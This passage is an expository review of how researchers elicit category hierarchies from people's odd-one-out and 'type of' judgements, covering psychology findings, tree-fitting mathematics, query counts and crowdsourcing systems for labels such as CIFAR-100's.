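Hierarchies are appealing partly because they save learning. Anyone who knows that animals breathe doesn't have to learn it again for terriers. Steven Sloman argued in *Categorical Inference Is Not a Tree* (1998) that people don't reliably apply what they know about a category to the narrower categories within it. Jönsson and Hampton describe one of the findings, that people find the argument "All birds have ulnars, therefore all robins have ulnars" stronger than the same argument starting from "All animals have ulnars". Both arguments are valid, since robins are birds and birds are animals. But people seem to judge them by resemblance, and robins resemble birds in general more than they resemble animals in general.

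Jönsson and Hampton report a similar effect in *The inverse conjunction fallacy*. People would accept a statement about all sofas but reject it, or feel less sure of it, for all uncomfortable handmade sofas. *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* (2021) calls this "clearly fallacious" but notes that the size of such effects depends on how researchers present the material. A person who hears "uncomfortable handmade" may reasonably wonder why the speaker mentioned it.

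In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic tested whether people form a mental hierarchy of categories even in ideal conditions. An influential theory from 1969 holds that memory links terrier to dog and dog to animal, so confirming "a terrier is an animal" should take longer than confirming "a terrier is a dog". This is hard to test with familiar categories, because people may have memorised shortcuts such as "whales are mammals". Murphy and colleagues therefore taught people new material in three experiments, using coloured shapes with nested features, then made-up bugs in nested categories, then a whole tree of invented categories. The delays did not match the theory in any of the three. They matched it only in a fourth experiment, in which people memorised pairs of category names. The paper concludes that storing a hierarchy and reasoning with it is possible, but "difficult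 and avoided whenever possible".

This is less of a problem for elicitation than it sounds. A person who has never stored "poodles are animals" can infer it from what poodles are like, and so gives the same answer as someone who has stored it. Problems arise with unusual members of a category, whose features don't match their place in the tree.

### Bread and breakfast

Food, which Rosch and colleagues had set aside, became the standard example of a domain that can be grouped well in more than one way. *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999) reports seven studies in which people thought up categories for foods, rated how well foods fit them, and sorted foods into groups. People organised food by kind, such as vegetables and meats, and also by occasion, such as breakfast foods and snacks. When sorting, they mostly used kind, though occasion had some influence. When guessing new facts about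 a food, they relied on kind for what it contains and on occasion for when people eat it.

A bagel is both a bread and a breakfast food, and neither category contains the other. Murphy and Ross (1999), in *Induction with cross-classified categories*, ran six experiments on foods like this. People combined the two categories in a single guess mainly when the instructions and procedure encouraged it. People know both ways of grouping foods but tend to use one at a time, so a single sorting task can produce a clean tree without revealing that there is a second one.

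*To Be or Not to Be* (2026) examined how transforming an item affects people's judgements of its category. These judgements differed between foods and other things, and older participants also distinguished processed foods from natural ones. The paper concludes that one strategy for categorising is not enough for both foods and other things.

A hierarchy that allows only one parent per category can record only one of the two groups a bagel belongs to. Allowing several parents would preserve both, but would make it harder to determine how far apart two categories are.

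### Experts, cultures and neighbours

Even the basic level depends on who is asked. Most students in Rosch and colleagues' experiments could say little about types of airplane, but one participant, a former airplane mechanic, listed many more attributes, described different movements for different engines, and pictured airplanes from underneath. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) studied this effect systematically with dog experts and bird experts. In their own field, the experts used narrow names as often as basic-level names and recognised things just as fast at the narrow level. ImageNet's dog breeds are therefore probably a natural place to start for a dog breeder but not for most people.

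Experts also disagree about how to group things. *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts* (Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran, 1997) compared how botanists, landscapers and park maintenance workers sort trees. The botanists and maintenance workers gave different weight to the trees' physical features. The landscapers sorted by use, such as where to plant a tree.

A well-known cultural difference is how often people group things taxonomically rather than thematically. Things are taxonomically related if they are the same kind of thing, like a monkey and a panda, and thematically related if they occur together, like a monkey and the banana it eats. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, gave Chinese and European American students sets of three words and asked which two went together most closely. The Chinese students chose the thematic pair more often. Bilingual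 students from mainland China and Taiwan chose it less often when tested in English, but still more often than the Americans. The test language made no difference for students from Hong Kong and Singapore. The groups differ in which pairing they tend to choose, but Chinese students also know that monkeys and pandas are both animals.

People in the same place also differ, and generally don't know it. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected similarity judgements and feature ratings for common animals and for politicians, and estimated that English speakers hold ten to thirty or more distinct versions of each concept. The exact count depends on how finely the statistical method divides the answers. Participants also greatly overestimated how many others would agree with them. Respondents therefore cannot warn a researcher that a question is contentious,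 because each of them thinks the answer is obvious.

### What survives of the tree

Much of the inconsistency in how people categorize things involves borderline cases. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to make 540 yes-or-no judgements about whether an item belonged to a category, then to repeat them all in a second session. The students agreed with one another and with their earlier answers about clear members of a category, such as a chair as furniture, and clear non-members, such as a cucumber, but they disagreed with one another and often with themselves about cases in between, such as bookends. A dataset of mostly typical apples and chairs should therefore yield a fairly stable hierarchy, and repeating some questions is an easy way to find the items people classify inconsistently.

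Agreement on natural kinds also extends across groups. Barbara Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, parts, and categories*, cite work in anthropology and linguistics that found regularities in how different languages classify things, which scholars had once assumed each culture did arbitrarily. The tree study also supports this, because its landscapers sorted trees by use but did not reason from those groups when they had to guess which trees would be susceptible to the same disease. Rosch and colleagues found tentative evidence of similar agreement in American Sign Language, which had settled signs for 90% of their basic-level household objects, 33% of the broader categories and 8% of the narrower ones. That study had only four informants, who lived among the same objects as English speakers.

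A tree can also summarise similarity judgements well even if memory isn't organised as a tree. In his 1977 paper, Tversky had 48 students rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, from airplane to sled. Features listed by other students predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation rose to 0.94 when a tree-fitting procedure set the weights of the features, but that procedure had an advantage because it used the ratings themselves.

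The most useful defence of hierarchies is a conditional one. Kemp and Tenenbaum (2008), in *The Discovery of Structural Form*, wrote a program that chooses among eight kinds of structure, including separate clusters, a line, a ring, a grid and a tree. For data D, it looks for the form F and the particular structure S that maximise

P(S, F | D) ∝ P(D | S) · P(S | F) · P(F)

The first factor rewards a structure that explains the data, and the second penalises one that is needlessly complicated for its form. The program chose a tree for the features of animals, a ring for people's similarity ratings of colours, and a line from left to right for the votes of US Supreme Court judges. A tree suits animals because species evolved by branching. No comparable process produced breakfast foods or furniture, yet CIFAR-100 imposes the same two-level structure of classes and superclasses on animals, household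 furniture, and fruit and vegetables.

### The wording of the question

Researchers can ask people what something looks like, what it is a kind of, or what it belongs with, and the answers can differ. A bat looks like a bird, is a kind of mammal, and belongs with caves. Researchers need answers about appearance to judge whether a classifier's mistakes are understandable from the photographs, and answers about kind to build a hierarchy such as poodle, dog, animal.

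"Belongs with", or the similar "goes together", is the riskiest of the three because it leaves the relation open. In studies before 1976, adults asked to put together the things that go together mostly grouped them by kind, while young children made up stories and associations. When Rosch and colleagues added "the same kind of thing" to the instruction and changed the pictures so that children could match shoes with shoes, even kindergarten children sorted almost perfectly. The researchers mainly credited the pictures. Only half of the youngest children succeeded when they had to group shoes with shirts under the same instruction.

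Small changes to the wording "is a kind of" probably matter as well. Hampton suspected that most of the students who accepted that chairs are furniture would have said no to "Are *all* chairs furniture?" The question with "all" is the right one for a strict tree, but it is too demanding for a hierarchy that matches how people talk, because a single exception, such as a car seat, makes the answer no.

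Telling people what their answers are for doesn't seem to help much. In *Effects of classification context on categorization in natural categories*, Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) asked people to classify borderline items from eight categories for different purposes, some practical and some technical. The purpose generally made little difference to which items people included or how much they agreed with each other. A researcher who wants answers about one particular relation is probably better off naming it in the question than explaining what the answers are for.

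## How answers are turned into a tree

Each odd-one-out answer concerns only three items, so researchers need a rule for combining thousands of answers into one hierarchy. They also need to know whether a hierarchy fits the answers at all. The studies below cover the step from answers to hierarchy. None of them trains a classifier, and many use simulated answers instead of real people's.

### What makes a set of distances a tree

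A rooted tree branches from a single point, the root, down to its leaves, which are the items. Each branching point represents the cluster of all the leaves below it. For any two clusters, either one contains the other or they share no items. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Clustering Using Ordinal Queries*, Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe (2017) call two items closer to each other than to a third if some cluster contains both of them but not the third. If a tree puts poodle and terrier under dog, and dog and trout under animal, then trout is the odd one out, because the dog cluster contains poodle and terrier but not trout.

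To turn such a tree into distances, one can give each branching point a height and let the distance between two items be the height of the lowest point that joins them. These distances satisfy the ultrametric condition, which says that for any three items x, y and z:

d(x, y) ≤ max(d(x, z), d(y, z))

In a strict hierarchy, the two largest of the three distances between any three categories must be equal. Suppose poodle and terrier join at height 2 and trout joins them at height 6. Poodle and terrier are then 2 apart, and trout is 6 from each. If trout were instead 5 from poodle and 6 from terrier, the distances would not fit a strict hierarchy.

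People's judgements are rarely that even. *Additive Similarity Trees* (Sattath and Tversky, 1977) described a less restrictive model, in which the distance between two items is the length of the path joining them and branches can differ in length. A penguin can then have a long branch of its own, which puts it far from other birds but keeps it in the bird group.

Additive trees satisfy the four-point condition. For any four items, one adds up the distances in three ways:

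d(a, b) + d(c, d), d(a, c) + d(b, d), d(a, d) + d(b, c)

For any four items a, b, c and d in a tree, the two largest of the sums ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc must be equal. Suppose a and b hang from one junction on branches of length 1 and 3, c and d hang from another on branches of length 2 and 4, and a link of length 2 connects the junctions. The distances are 4 for ab, 6 for cd, 5 for ac, 9 for bd, and 7 for both ad and bc. The sums are 10, 14 and 14, so the condition holds. The same distances fail the ultrametric condition because a, b and c are 4, 5 and 7 apart, and the two largest of these distances differ.

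An additive tree has no built-in root, so researchers who want a concept hierarchy have to choose a root, and their choice affects which groups of items count as clusters.

Some similarities fit neither kind of tree. For example, four faces might combine a round or long shape with a smile or a frown. Two faces are 1 apart if they share one of these traits and 2 apart if they share neither. Pairing the faces by shape and adding the distances within the pairs gives 1 + 1 = 2. Pairing them by expression also gives 2, but pairing opposites gives 2 + 2 = 4. An additive tree requires the two largest sums to be equal, so none fits. Corter and Tversky (1986), in *Extended Similarity Trees*, ran Sattath and Tversky's program, ADDTREE, on similarities between such faces. It grouped the faces by shape, so the tree could not show that faces with the same expression were also alike. Foods such as bagels,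 which belong with both breads and breakfast foods, cause the same problem.

### Dolphin, whale, shark and beaver

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten people see every triplet of dolphin (D), whale (W), shark (S) and beaver (B) and pick the odd one out. This keeps the other two together, and the table shows how many people kept each pair.

| Triplet | Pairs kept together |
|---|---|
| D, W, S | DW 7, DS 2, WS 1 |
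| D, W, B | DW 9, DB 1, WB 0 |
| D, S, B | DS 8, DB 2, SB 0 |
| W, S, B | WS 8, WB 1, SB 1 |

Each pair appears in two triplets, so ten people can keep it together up to 20 times. They kept dolphin and whale together 7 + 9 = 16 times, so the pair's similarity is 16/20 = 0.80. The other similarities are 0.50 for DS, 0.45 for WS, 0.15 for DB, and 0.05 for both WB and SB.

Average linkage is a common way to build a tree from such numbers. Each item starts as its own cluster, and the procedure repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. The similarity of clusters G and H is the average over all pairs with one item in each:

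s(G, H) = Σ s(i, j) / (|G| · |H|)

Here |G| and |H| are the numbers of items in the two clusters. Dolphin and whale merge first, at 0.80. The new cluster's similarity to shark is (0.50 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475, and its similarity to beaver is (0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10. Shark and beaver have a similarity of 0.05, so shark joins the dolphin-whale cluster next, at 0.475. Beaver joins last, at (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.083.

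CIFAR-100's label hierarchy instead groups dolphin, whale and beaver as aquatic mammals and puts the shark with the fish. If people followed this hierarchy, they would pick the shark as the odd one out whenever it appeared with two of the others. Only 10 of the 30 answers to those three triplets were the shark, as expected from guessing. The elicited tree matches 23 of the 30. The invented respondents probably judged by body shape, and they might have grouped the animals as CIFAR-100 does if the question had been about kinds of animal.

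The similarities also depend on which items the researcher included. People kept dolphin and shark together 8 times out of 10 when the third item was a beaver, but only 2 times out of 10 when it was a whale. Their similarity of 0.50 is the average of these two rates, and would have been 0.80 without the whale.

Average linkage also smooths over small differences. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the three distances between dolphin, whale and shark are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.55. These narrowly fail the ultrametric condition, which requires the two largest to be equal, so the tree replaces both with 0.525. An additive tree could keep them different, and the four-point condition nearly holds here, with sums of 1.15, 1.40 and 1.45.

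### How many questions it takes

Four items form four triplets, but the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 161,700 (100 × 99 × 98 / 6). If ten people judged each triplet and each answer took five seconds, judging them all would take about 2,250 hours. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form about 166 million triplets.

Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe show that building a tree of n items takes at most n log₂ n questions if every answer is correct and each question can depend on earlier answers. That is about 660 questions for 100 items and just under 10,000 for 1,000 items. The method, which goes back to Pearl and Tarsi, adds one item at a time to a growing tree. It picks a branching point near the middle of the possible places for the new item and takes one existing item from each side. People then choose which two of the three items belong together. If they pair the new item with one of the existing items, it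 belongs on that item's side. If they pair the two existing items, the new item belongs outside the cluster under that branching point. Each answer rules out about half of the remaining places.

Suppose the tree already has dolphin and whale together, with shark next to them, and the new item is the beaver. One question can cover dolphin, shark and beaver. If the person groups dolphin with shark, the beaver goes outside the group of dolphin, whale and shark, so one question is enough to place it.

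But 2 of the 10 invented respondents kept dolphin and beaver together. If one of those two happened to answer the question, the method would place the beaver on the dolphin and whale side. The next question would be about dolphin, whale and beaver. Most people would keep dolphin and whale together, so the beaver would end up beside that pair, with the shark outside. One minority answer would then have produced CIFAR-100's grouping, because a method that uses few questions has few chances to reveal a mistake.

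Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe therefore also analyse wrong answers. They assume that each answer is correct with a fixed probability above one half, independently of the others, and that repeating a question gets a fresh answer. The number of questions needed still grows in proportion to n log n, but the multiplier rises as the probability of a correct answer approaches one half. If wrong answers instead stay the same when questions are repeated, no method can reliably recover the exact tree from triplets.

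Both assumptions are doubtful for people. A person who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it, and asking someone else doesn't help if most people share the same misconception. On a hard triplet, even the most popular answer may get less than half of the votes. The analysis also assumes that a true tree exists and that every cluster splits into exactly two. CIFAR-100 has no level between class and superclass, so three classes from the same superclass have no correct odd one out. If many items hang from a single branching point, the number of questions can grow with n².

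Choosing questions one at a time is awkward when hundreds of people are answering at once. Researchers could instead fix all the triplets in advance, but Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that the number needed then grows with n³ in the worst case, even without errors. Their proof uses a tree whose items form groups of four. To learn how a group divides, a researcher has to ask about three of its members, but doesn't know which items are in the group. So for a good chance of learning the whole tree, the researcher has to ask about nearly a quarter of all possible triplets.

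Ghoshdastidar, Perrot and von Luxburg (2018), in *Foundations of Comparison-Based Hierarchical Clustering*, study a different question, whether items i and j are more similar than items k and l. Their model also places the error in the similarities instead of the answers. Each pair's similarity is a value set by the true tree plus a random disturbance, and the answers are accurate comparisons of these disturbed similarities, so repeating a question cannot remove this error.

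Average linkage needs numerical similarities, which these comparisons don't provide. Ghoshdastidar and colleagues work around this by treating two items as similar if they compare in the same way with other items. For example, suppose dolphins and whales both resemble sharks more than the two items in a reference pair resemble each other, and both resemble beavers less than that. This counts in favour of grouping dolphins with whales. For a tree with a fixed number of levels and sufficiently large bottom-level groups, the method recovers the exact tree from on the order of N ln N chosen comparisons, where N is the number of items. If the comparisons are drawn at random, the guarantee requires on the order of N^(7/2) ln N. Two simpler procedures, single and complete linkage, compare clusters by their most similar or least similar pair. They need at least on the order of N² chosen comparisons,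 and their guarantee also requires the gaps between levels to grow relative to the disturbances as N increases.

In practice, random comparisons did better than these guarantees suggest. On three standard datasets, including one of animals, the methods built trees of about the same quality from 1% of all possible comparisons as from 10%. A computer generated those comparisons from the items' recorded features, so the result doesn't show how many answers researchers would need from people.

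Another way to ask fewer questions is to use what is already known about the items. Vikram and Dasgupta (2016), in *Interactive Bayesian Hierarchical Clustering*, consider even n log n questions impractical for one user with a large dataset. Their program combines a user's triplets with the items' features, using a probability distribution over hierarchies. It shows the user a small part of its current tree, and the user either accepts it or corrects it with a triplet. In tests on four datasets, this generally brought the program closer to the target tree than the same number of ordinary odd-one-out questions. The users were simulated and never contradicted themselves. Each correction also takes more effort than an odd-one-out question, because the user has to inspect a tree of ten items.

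### Answers that fit no tree

The notation ab|c means an answer that keeps a and b together and leaves out c. No rooted tree satisfies all three of the answers ab|c, bc|d and ad|b. The first requires a cluster with a and b but not c, and the second requires a cluster with b and c but not d. Both clusters contain b, so one must lie inside the other, and the cluster with c must be the larger one. It then contains a, b and c but not d, so a and b are closer to each other than either is to d. This contradicts ad|b, which requires a to be closer to d than to b.

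Vikram and Dasgupta describe a general test from 1981 called BUILD. It draws a line between each pair of items that an answer keeps together. The first split of the tree cannot separate such a pair, because the only cluster containing both would then be the whole set, which also includes the item the answer leaves out. If the lines connect all the items, no first split is possible and no tree fits. Here the lines link d to a, a to b, and b to c, so the test fails. If the items fall into separate pieces, BUILD splits the tree between the pieces and repeats the test inside each one. The most popular answers in the dolphin example connect dolphin, whale and shark but leave the beaver by itself, so the beaver splits off first.

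Average linkage builds a tree without any such warning. Given only the three contradictory answers, it joins a with d, then b with c, and then the two pairs. The resulting tree contradicts ab|c but looks as orderly as any other.

The contradiction can arise even when people answer carefully. Suppose someone judges fish only by length, and fish d is 10 cm long, a is 12 cm, b is 16 cm and c is 21 cm. Among a, b and c, the closest pair is a and b, which differ by 4 cm, so the answer is ab|c. Fish b and c differ by 5 cm while b and d differ by 6, which gives bc|d, and a and d differ by only 2, which gives ad|b. All three answers are correct, but no rooted tree can represent them together. An additive tree can represent the lengths because it can be a line, and the two largest of the three sums (7, 15 and 15) are equal.

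When no tree satisfies every answer, researchers might look for the tree that satisfies the most. A random tree with two branches at every split satisfies about a third of the answers, because each triplet has three possible answers. *Triplet Reconstruction and all other Phylogenetic CSPs are Approximation Resistant* (2022) shows that, under a widely used conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient method is guaranteed to do substantially better in every case. But real answers usually agree with one another much more than the answers in the hardest cases do, so ordinary methods can still find useful trees.

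### Checking the fit

The cophenetic correlation compares the similarity of each pair of items, according to people's answers, with the level at which the tree joins that pair. In the dolphin example, the similarities are 0.80, 0.50, 0.45, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, and the corresponding levels in the tree are 0.80, 0.475, 0.475, 0.083, 0.083 and 0.083. The correlation is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. CIFAR-100's grouping has only two levels, the same superclass or a different one. Its correlation with the same similarities is exactly zero, because the pairs it groups together and the pairs it separates have the same average similarity, 0.33.

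Average linkage has to break a tie for the four faces. Depending on how it does so, it groups them by shape or by expression. Either tree has a cophenetic correlation of only 0.50, which shows that it leaves out something important.

A high value is less informative, because the procedure built the tree to match the same similarities. The tree may reflect chance patterns in the answers, especially when there are few answers per pair. A fairer test is to set some triplets aside, build the tree from the rest, and count how many of the held-out answers it predicts. Vikram and Dasgupta use a similar measure called triplet distance, which is the share of a target tree's triplets that another tree gets wrong. Researchers who have people's answers but no target tree can instead calculate the share of held-out answers that the tree gets wrong. They should hold out all the answers to a triplet, not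 just some. Otherwise the tree may do well because it was built from other people's answers about the same three items.

Triplets whose answers follow from earlier ones are especially useful for testing whether people's answers come from a tree. If people say ab|c and bc|d, any tree that satisfies both must also contain ac|d, so someone trying to save questions would skip that triplet.

People disagree, so a tree's score should be compared with the noise ceiling, the highest score that any fixed set of predictions could get. The dolphin tree predicts the most popular answer to all four triplets and matches 7 + 9 + 8 + 8 = 32 of the 40 answers. No other predictions could match more, so the noise ceiling here is 80%.

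An easy split can also inflate the score. Suppose a dataset has 50 animals and 50 vehicles, and everyone separates the two groups. About 76% of the triplets contain two items from one group and one from the other. A tree that gets only this split right and guesses everywhere else would still score about 84%. Researchers should therefore also report the score for triplets whose items all come from the same group, where this tree would get only a third right.

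### Random error or a different structure

Suppose a tree predicts 65% of held-out answers when the noise ceiling is 80%. The researchers may have had too few answers to find the right tree, or the similarities may not form a tree. Collecting more answers helps to tell which, because more accurate estimates should shrink a gap caused by random error. But if people judge faces by both shape and expression, for example, the gap will remain however many answers the researchers collect.

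Contradictory triplets allow a more direct check. After finding ab|c, bc|d and ad|b, a researcher can ask each of the three questions 20 more times. If one of the original answers is no longer the most common, the contradiction was probably an accident. If people give each original answer 18 times out of 20, carelessness is unlikely to explain the contradiction.

Even then, the contradiction may come from combining different people. Each person in this invented example has a perfectly consistent tree, with brackets showing which items join first:

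| Person | Tree | Answer on a, b, c | Answer on b, c, d | Answer on a, b, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ((a, b), c), d | ab | bc | ab |
| 2 | (a, d), (b, c) | bc | bc | ad |
| 3 | ((a, d), b), c | ab | bd | ad |
| Majority | none | ab | bc | ad |

The three majority answers cannot all fit in one tree. Asking more people of the same three types would only make the contradiction look more certain. To detect this problem, researchers need enough answers from each person to test whether that person's own answers fit a tree. If most people pass this test but the group's majority answers fail it, researchers should build several trees instead of one.

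*Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, 2023) develops tests that use one person's repeated answers. The only assumption is that the person more often chooses the item that seems closer. If dolphin and whale form a cluster without shark, a strict hierarchy puts both at the same distance from shark, so someone asked many times whether a dolphin or a whale is more like a shark should choose each about half the time. A steady preference for the dolphin counts against a strict hierarchy, even if the same person always picks the shark as the odd one out.

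No finite number of answers can prove an exact tie. Victor and colleagues therefore calculate how strongly the data favour a strict hierarchy, allowing for a small share of exact ties. A positive score favours a hierarchy, and a negative score counts against it. They calculate a separate score for additive trees, and compare both scores with those they get after randomly reversing some of the answers. In simulations with 15 items, distinguishing a strict hierarchy from other structures took four repetitions of each question when answers were reliable, and eight or more when they were unreliable.

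In one experiment, people judged the brightness of grey disks on a black or white surround. Their answers did not fit a strict hierarchy. When all the disks had the same surround, the answers fitted an additive tree well, as expected if brightness, like the length of the fish, varies along a line. When the surrounds differed, the fit was worse and varied between people.

Another experiment used 24 photographs of faces, chosen to form a hierarchy of age group, gender and individual. The full set did not fit a strict hierarchy, but the photographs within each age group did. Only two people judged the faces, and one was an author of the paper, so the result is weak evidence of how most people see faces. Still, it may be worth testing parts of a dataset separately, because a tree that doesn't fit the whole set may fit some of its categories.

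Researchers who already have a full table of similarities can use quicker checks. Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll compared trees with flat maps, which show items as points on a plane, with more dissimilar items farther apart. They found two properties of the data that help show which model suits it. One is the share of triangles with two long sides and one short side, a shape that fits the ultrametric condition. The other is how lopsided the distribution of distances is. In a balanced tree, more than half of all pairs meet only at the root, so large distances are common. When they applied both models to about twenty real data sets, one model clearly fit most of them better than the other, though which one varied between sets.

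## Tests of systems that build categories with people

People tire, misread questions and disagree with one another, so a method that works on simulated answers can still fail in practice. Researchers have tested several systems with paid workers and volunteers. Some produce a hierarchy of categories, and two others produce a classifier, one for makes and models of car and one for whatever a single user wants to find.

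### Categories from votes on items

Chilton, Little and colleagues (2013), in *Cascade*, first tried asking online workers how categories relate to each other. The answers were "wildly inconsistent". Some workers thought "air travel" meant the same as "flying", while others thought it was broader. The team concluded that people should not compare abstractions with each other, and built CASCADE, which only asks workers whether a category fits a particular item.

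The main tests used advice from the website Quora, such as travel tips. Some workers suggest a category for each tip, others vote for the best suggestions, and others judge which of the remaining categories fit each tip. CASCADE then builds the hierarchy from the overlaps between categories. For example, if 9 of the 10 tips about flights are also among the 30 tips about air travel, CASCADE puts "flights" under "air travel" because more than 75% of the flight tips are in both categories.

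This rule fails when two categories merely tend to occur together. CASCADE put "commitment" under "prioritizing" because most tips about commitment also mentioned priorities, though commitment isn't a kind of prioritizing. The team itself counted an average of 18.5 structural errors per 100 categories. About half of CASCADE's categories matched a category from at least one of four paid experts. The experts' categories matched each other's only slightly more often, at 55%.

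*Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2013) describes DELUGE, a system that labeled items about as accurately as CASCADE with 16 votes per item instead of 165. A vote is one worker's answer to one question. DELUGE needs fewer votes because it learns which categories occur together. Once workers say that an item is an actor, for example, it is probably also a person and probably not a location, so DELUGE asks about something less certain. DELUGE builds its tree from overlaps as CASCADE does, so it can make the same mistake about commitment.

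### A probability for every tree

In *Building Hierarchies of Concepts via Crowdsourcing*, Sun, Fox and colleagues (2015) returned to asking people about pairs of categories, but treated the answers as unreliable evidence. Their program estimates how probable each possible tree is instead of building just one.

There are a lot of possible trees. With 10 concepts, each concept can sit directly under a fixed top node or under any of the other nine. That gives 10 choices for each concept and 10¹⁰ combinations. Many of these contain loops, such as fruit under orange and orange under fruit. Without the loops, the number of trees for N concepts is

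(N + 1)^(N − 1)

This is 1,296 for 5 concepts and 2,357,947,691 for 10.

A program can't store billions of probabilities and revise them after every answer. Sun and colleagues instead give a weight to each possible link between a parent and a child, which takes only 100 weights for 10 concepts. The probability of a tree T is

P(T) = (product of the weights of the links in T) / Z

where Z is the sum of these products over all trees, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Known formulas give Z and the probability of any single link without listing the trees.

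With two concepts, fruit and orange, there are three possible trees: orange under fruit, fruit under orange, or both directly under the top node. If all the weights start at 1, each tree has a probability of one third. If a worker then says that an orange is a type of fruit, and workers are wrong 10% of the time, the program multiplies the weight of the link from fruit to orange by 0.9/0.1, or 9. The tree with orange under fruit now has a probability of 9/11, or 82%, and the other two have 9% each. A second "yes" would raise the 82% to 98%, while a "no" would return all three trees to one third.

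### Why "type of" works better than "directly under"

The simplest question to process is whether one concept is directly under another, because the answer changes only one weight. But workers can't answer it reliably without knowing all the other concepts. Orange is directly under fruit in a short list of foods, but not if the list also contains citrus fruit. ImageNet's workers had a similar problem when they judged one proposed label without seeing the rest.

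Sun and colleagues therefore ask path questions, such as "Is orange a type of fruit?" The right answer is "yes" whether or not the list includes citrus fruit. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) describes a user study in which participants answered a similar question, "Is [sub-concept] an example of [parent concept]?", to check categories that a method had found inside a model.

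Path questions are harder to process. Fruit, citrus fruit and orange can form 16 trees. Orange is under fruit in five of them, directly in four and through citrus fruit in one. A "yes" to whether orange is under fruit should make all five more probable, but changing a single weight can't do that correctly.

The program approximates this by drawing 10,000 trees at random according to their current probabilities and giving more importance to those that better fit the new answer. It then looks for the link weights that best reproduce the adjusted sample. In the example with three concepts, an exact calculation assuming a 10% error rate would raise the combined probability of the five trees from 31% to 80%.

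### Choosing the next question

Random path questions are inefficient because most pairs of concepts are unrelated, so the answer is usually "no" and rules out little. Sun and colleagues choose the question with the highest guaranteed information gain, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the tree. For each possible question, the program estimates how much uncertainty would remain after a "yes" and after a "no", and takes the worse of the two. It then picks the question whose worse outcome is best. (The formula printed in the paper has a maximum where this description requires a minimum.)

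Suppose reliable answers have established that an orange is a type of fruit, which leaves five trees.

| Next question | Trees left after "yes" | Trees left after "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is citrus fruit a type of fruit? | 3 | 2 |
| Is an orange a type of citrus fruit? | 2 | 3 |
| Is fruit a type of citrus fruit? | 1 | 4 |
| Is citrus fruit a type of orange? | 1 | 4 |

The program would ask one of the first two questions, since either leaves at most three trees.

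In simulations with 15 concepts and error-free answers, 141 of the first 200 chosen questions got a "yes", compared with 54 of 200 random ones. With chosen questions, the program recovered the correct tree even when 10% of the answers were wrong, but with random questions it never recovered the 15-concept tree when there were errors.

### Scores against WordNet

Sun and colleagues compared their program with DELUGE on 33 category names that Bragg and colleagues had used, treating WordNet's hierarchy as the correct answer. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen correct link a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

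| System | Votes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| DELUGE | 1,600 | 0.79 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1,600 | 0.82 |
| DELUGE | 49,500 | 0.82 |
| Sun and colleagues | 6,000 | 0.97 |

The difference at 1,600 votes is small, and DELUGE barely improved with 30 times as many votes. Those votes came from 15 workers judging the same 100 items against all 33 names. The extra votes made the labels more reliable but added no new items, which may be why the hierarchy improved so little. DELUGE also had a harder task, because it sorts the items as well as the names.

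With 33 names there are 1,089 possible links, and only 33 are correct. If all of them count towards the score, then even with an AUC of 0.97 a correct link ranks below about 32 incorrect ones on average. Asking five people every possible path question would take no more than 6,000 votes, so choosing questions carefully saves little for a list this short.

A bigger limitation is that the test treats WordNet as correct. The result shows that ordinary workers can largely reproduce an expert hierarchy, but it cannot show that the workers' own hierarchy is better, because any disagreement with WordNet counts as an error. For example, workers who corrected WordNet's misplaced indigo bunting would lose points. To find out whether the workers' hierarchy is better, researchers would have to compare the two on another measure, such as how easily people find things with each.

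### The tomato and the ring finger

Sun and colleagues also built hierarchies of foods, kitchen products and body parts with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Eight workers answered each question. The program took the majority answer and used how much the workers disagreed to estimate how unreliable that answer was.

The most probable food tree put tomato under fruit, but placing it under vegetable also had a substantial probability. A single tree from a dictionary would not show this second possibility. The program treats disagreement between workers as error, so its probabilities don't show whether each worker was unsure or whether some were sure tomato was a fruit and others were sure it was a vegetable.

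The body-part tree mistakenly attached the ring finger and the thumb to the upper body instead of the hand, because only one of eight workers said that a ring finger is part of an arm. In a strict tree, if the hand is part of the arm, everything on the hand is part of the arm too. The workers didn't reason that way, and neither did Hampton's students when asked about car seats and furniture. More votes would not fix this, because the workers largely agreed with each other. A designer would have to drop the question about the arm or stop assuming that "part of" carries over from one level to the next.

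Path questions may have succeeded where Chilton and colleagues gave up on comparing categories because the categories were different. "Orange" and "fruit" have fairly settled meanings, while the meanings of "advice" and "what to bring" depend on what each worker has in mind. The class labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are mostly names of objects, so path questions should work better for them than for travel tips.

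The workers' speed is another reason for caution. Sun and colleagues report that workers took about four seconds on average to answer a batch of five questions. If that is right, they spent less than a second on each question, barely enough time to read it.

### Cars that look the same

In *Scalable Annotation of Fine-Grained Categories Without Experts*, Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017) used people's answers to revise the class labels themselves, rather than arrange them in a hierarchy. They started with 15,213 types of car listed on a sales website, organised by make, model, body type, year and trim (the version of a model). Many of these types are impossible to tell apart in a photograph. For example, the HD and LL trims of the 2011 Ford F-150 Supercrew look identical, while the SVT trim looks very different.

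The team showed workers photographs of two types of car and asked, "Are these two cars the same?" Each "yes" linked the two types, and every set of linked types became one class. The workers first compared trims from the same year, then the same trim across years. This reduced the 15,213 types to 2,657 classes.

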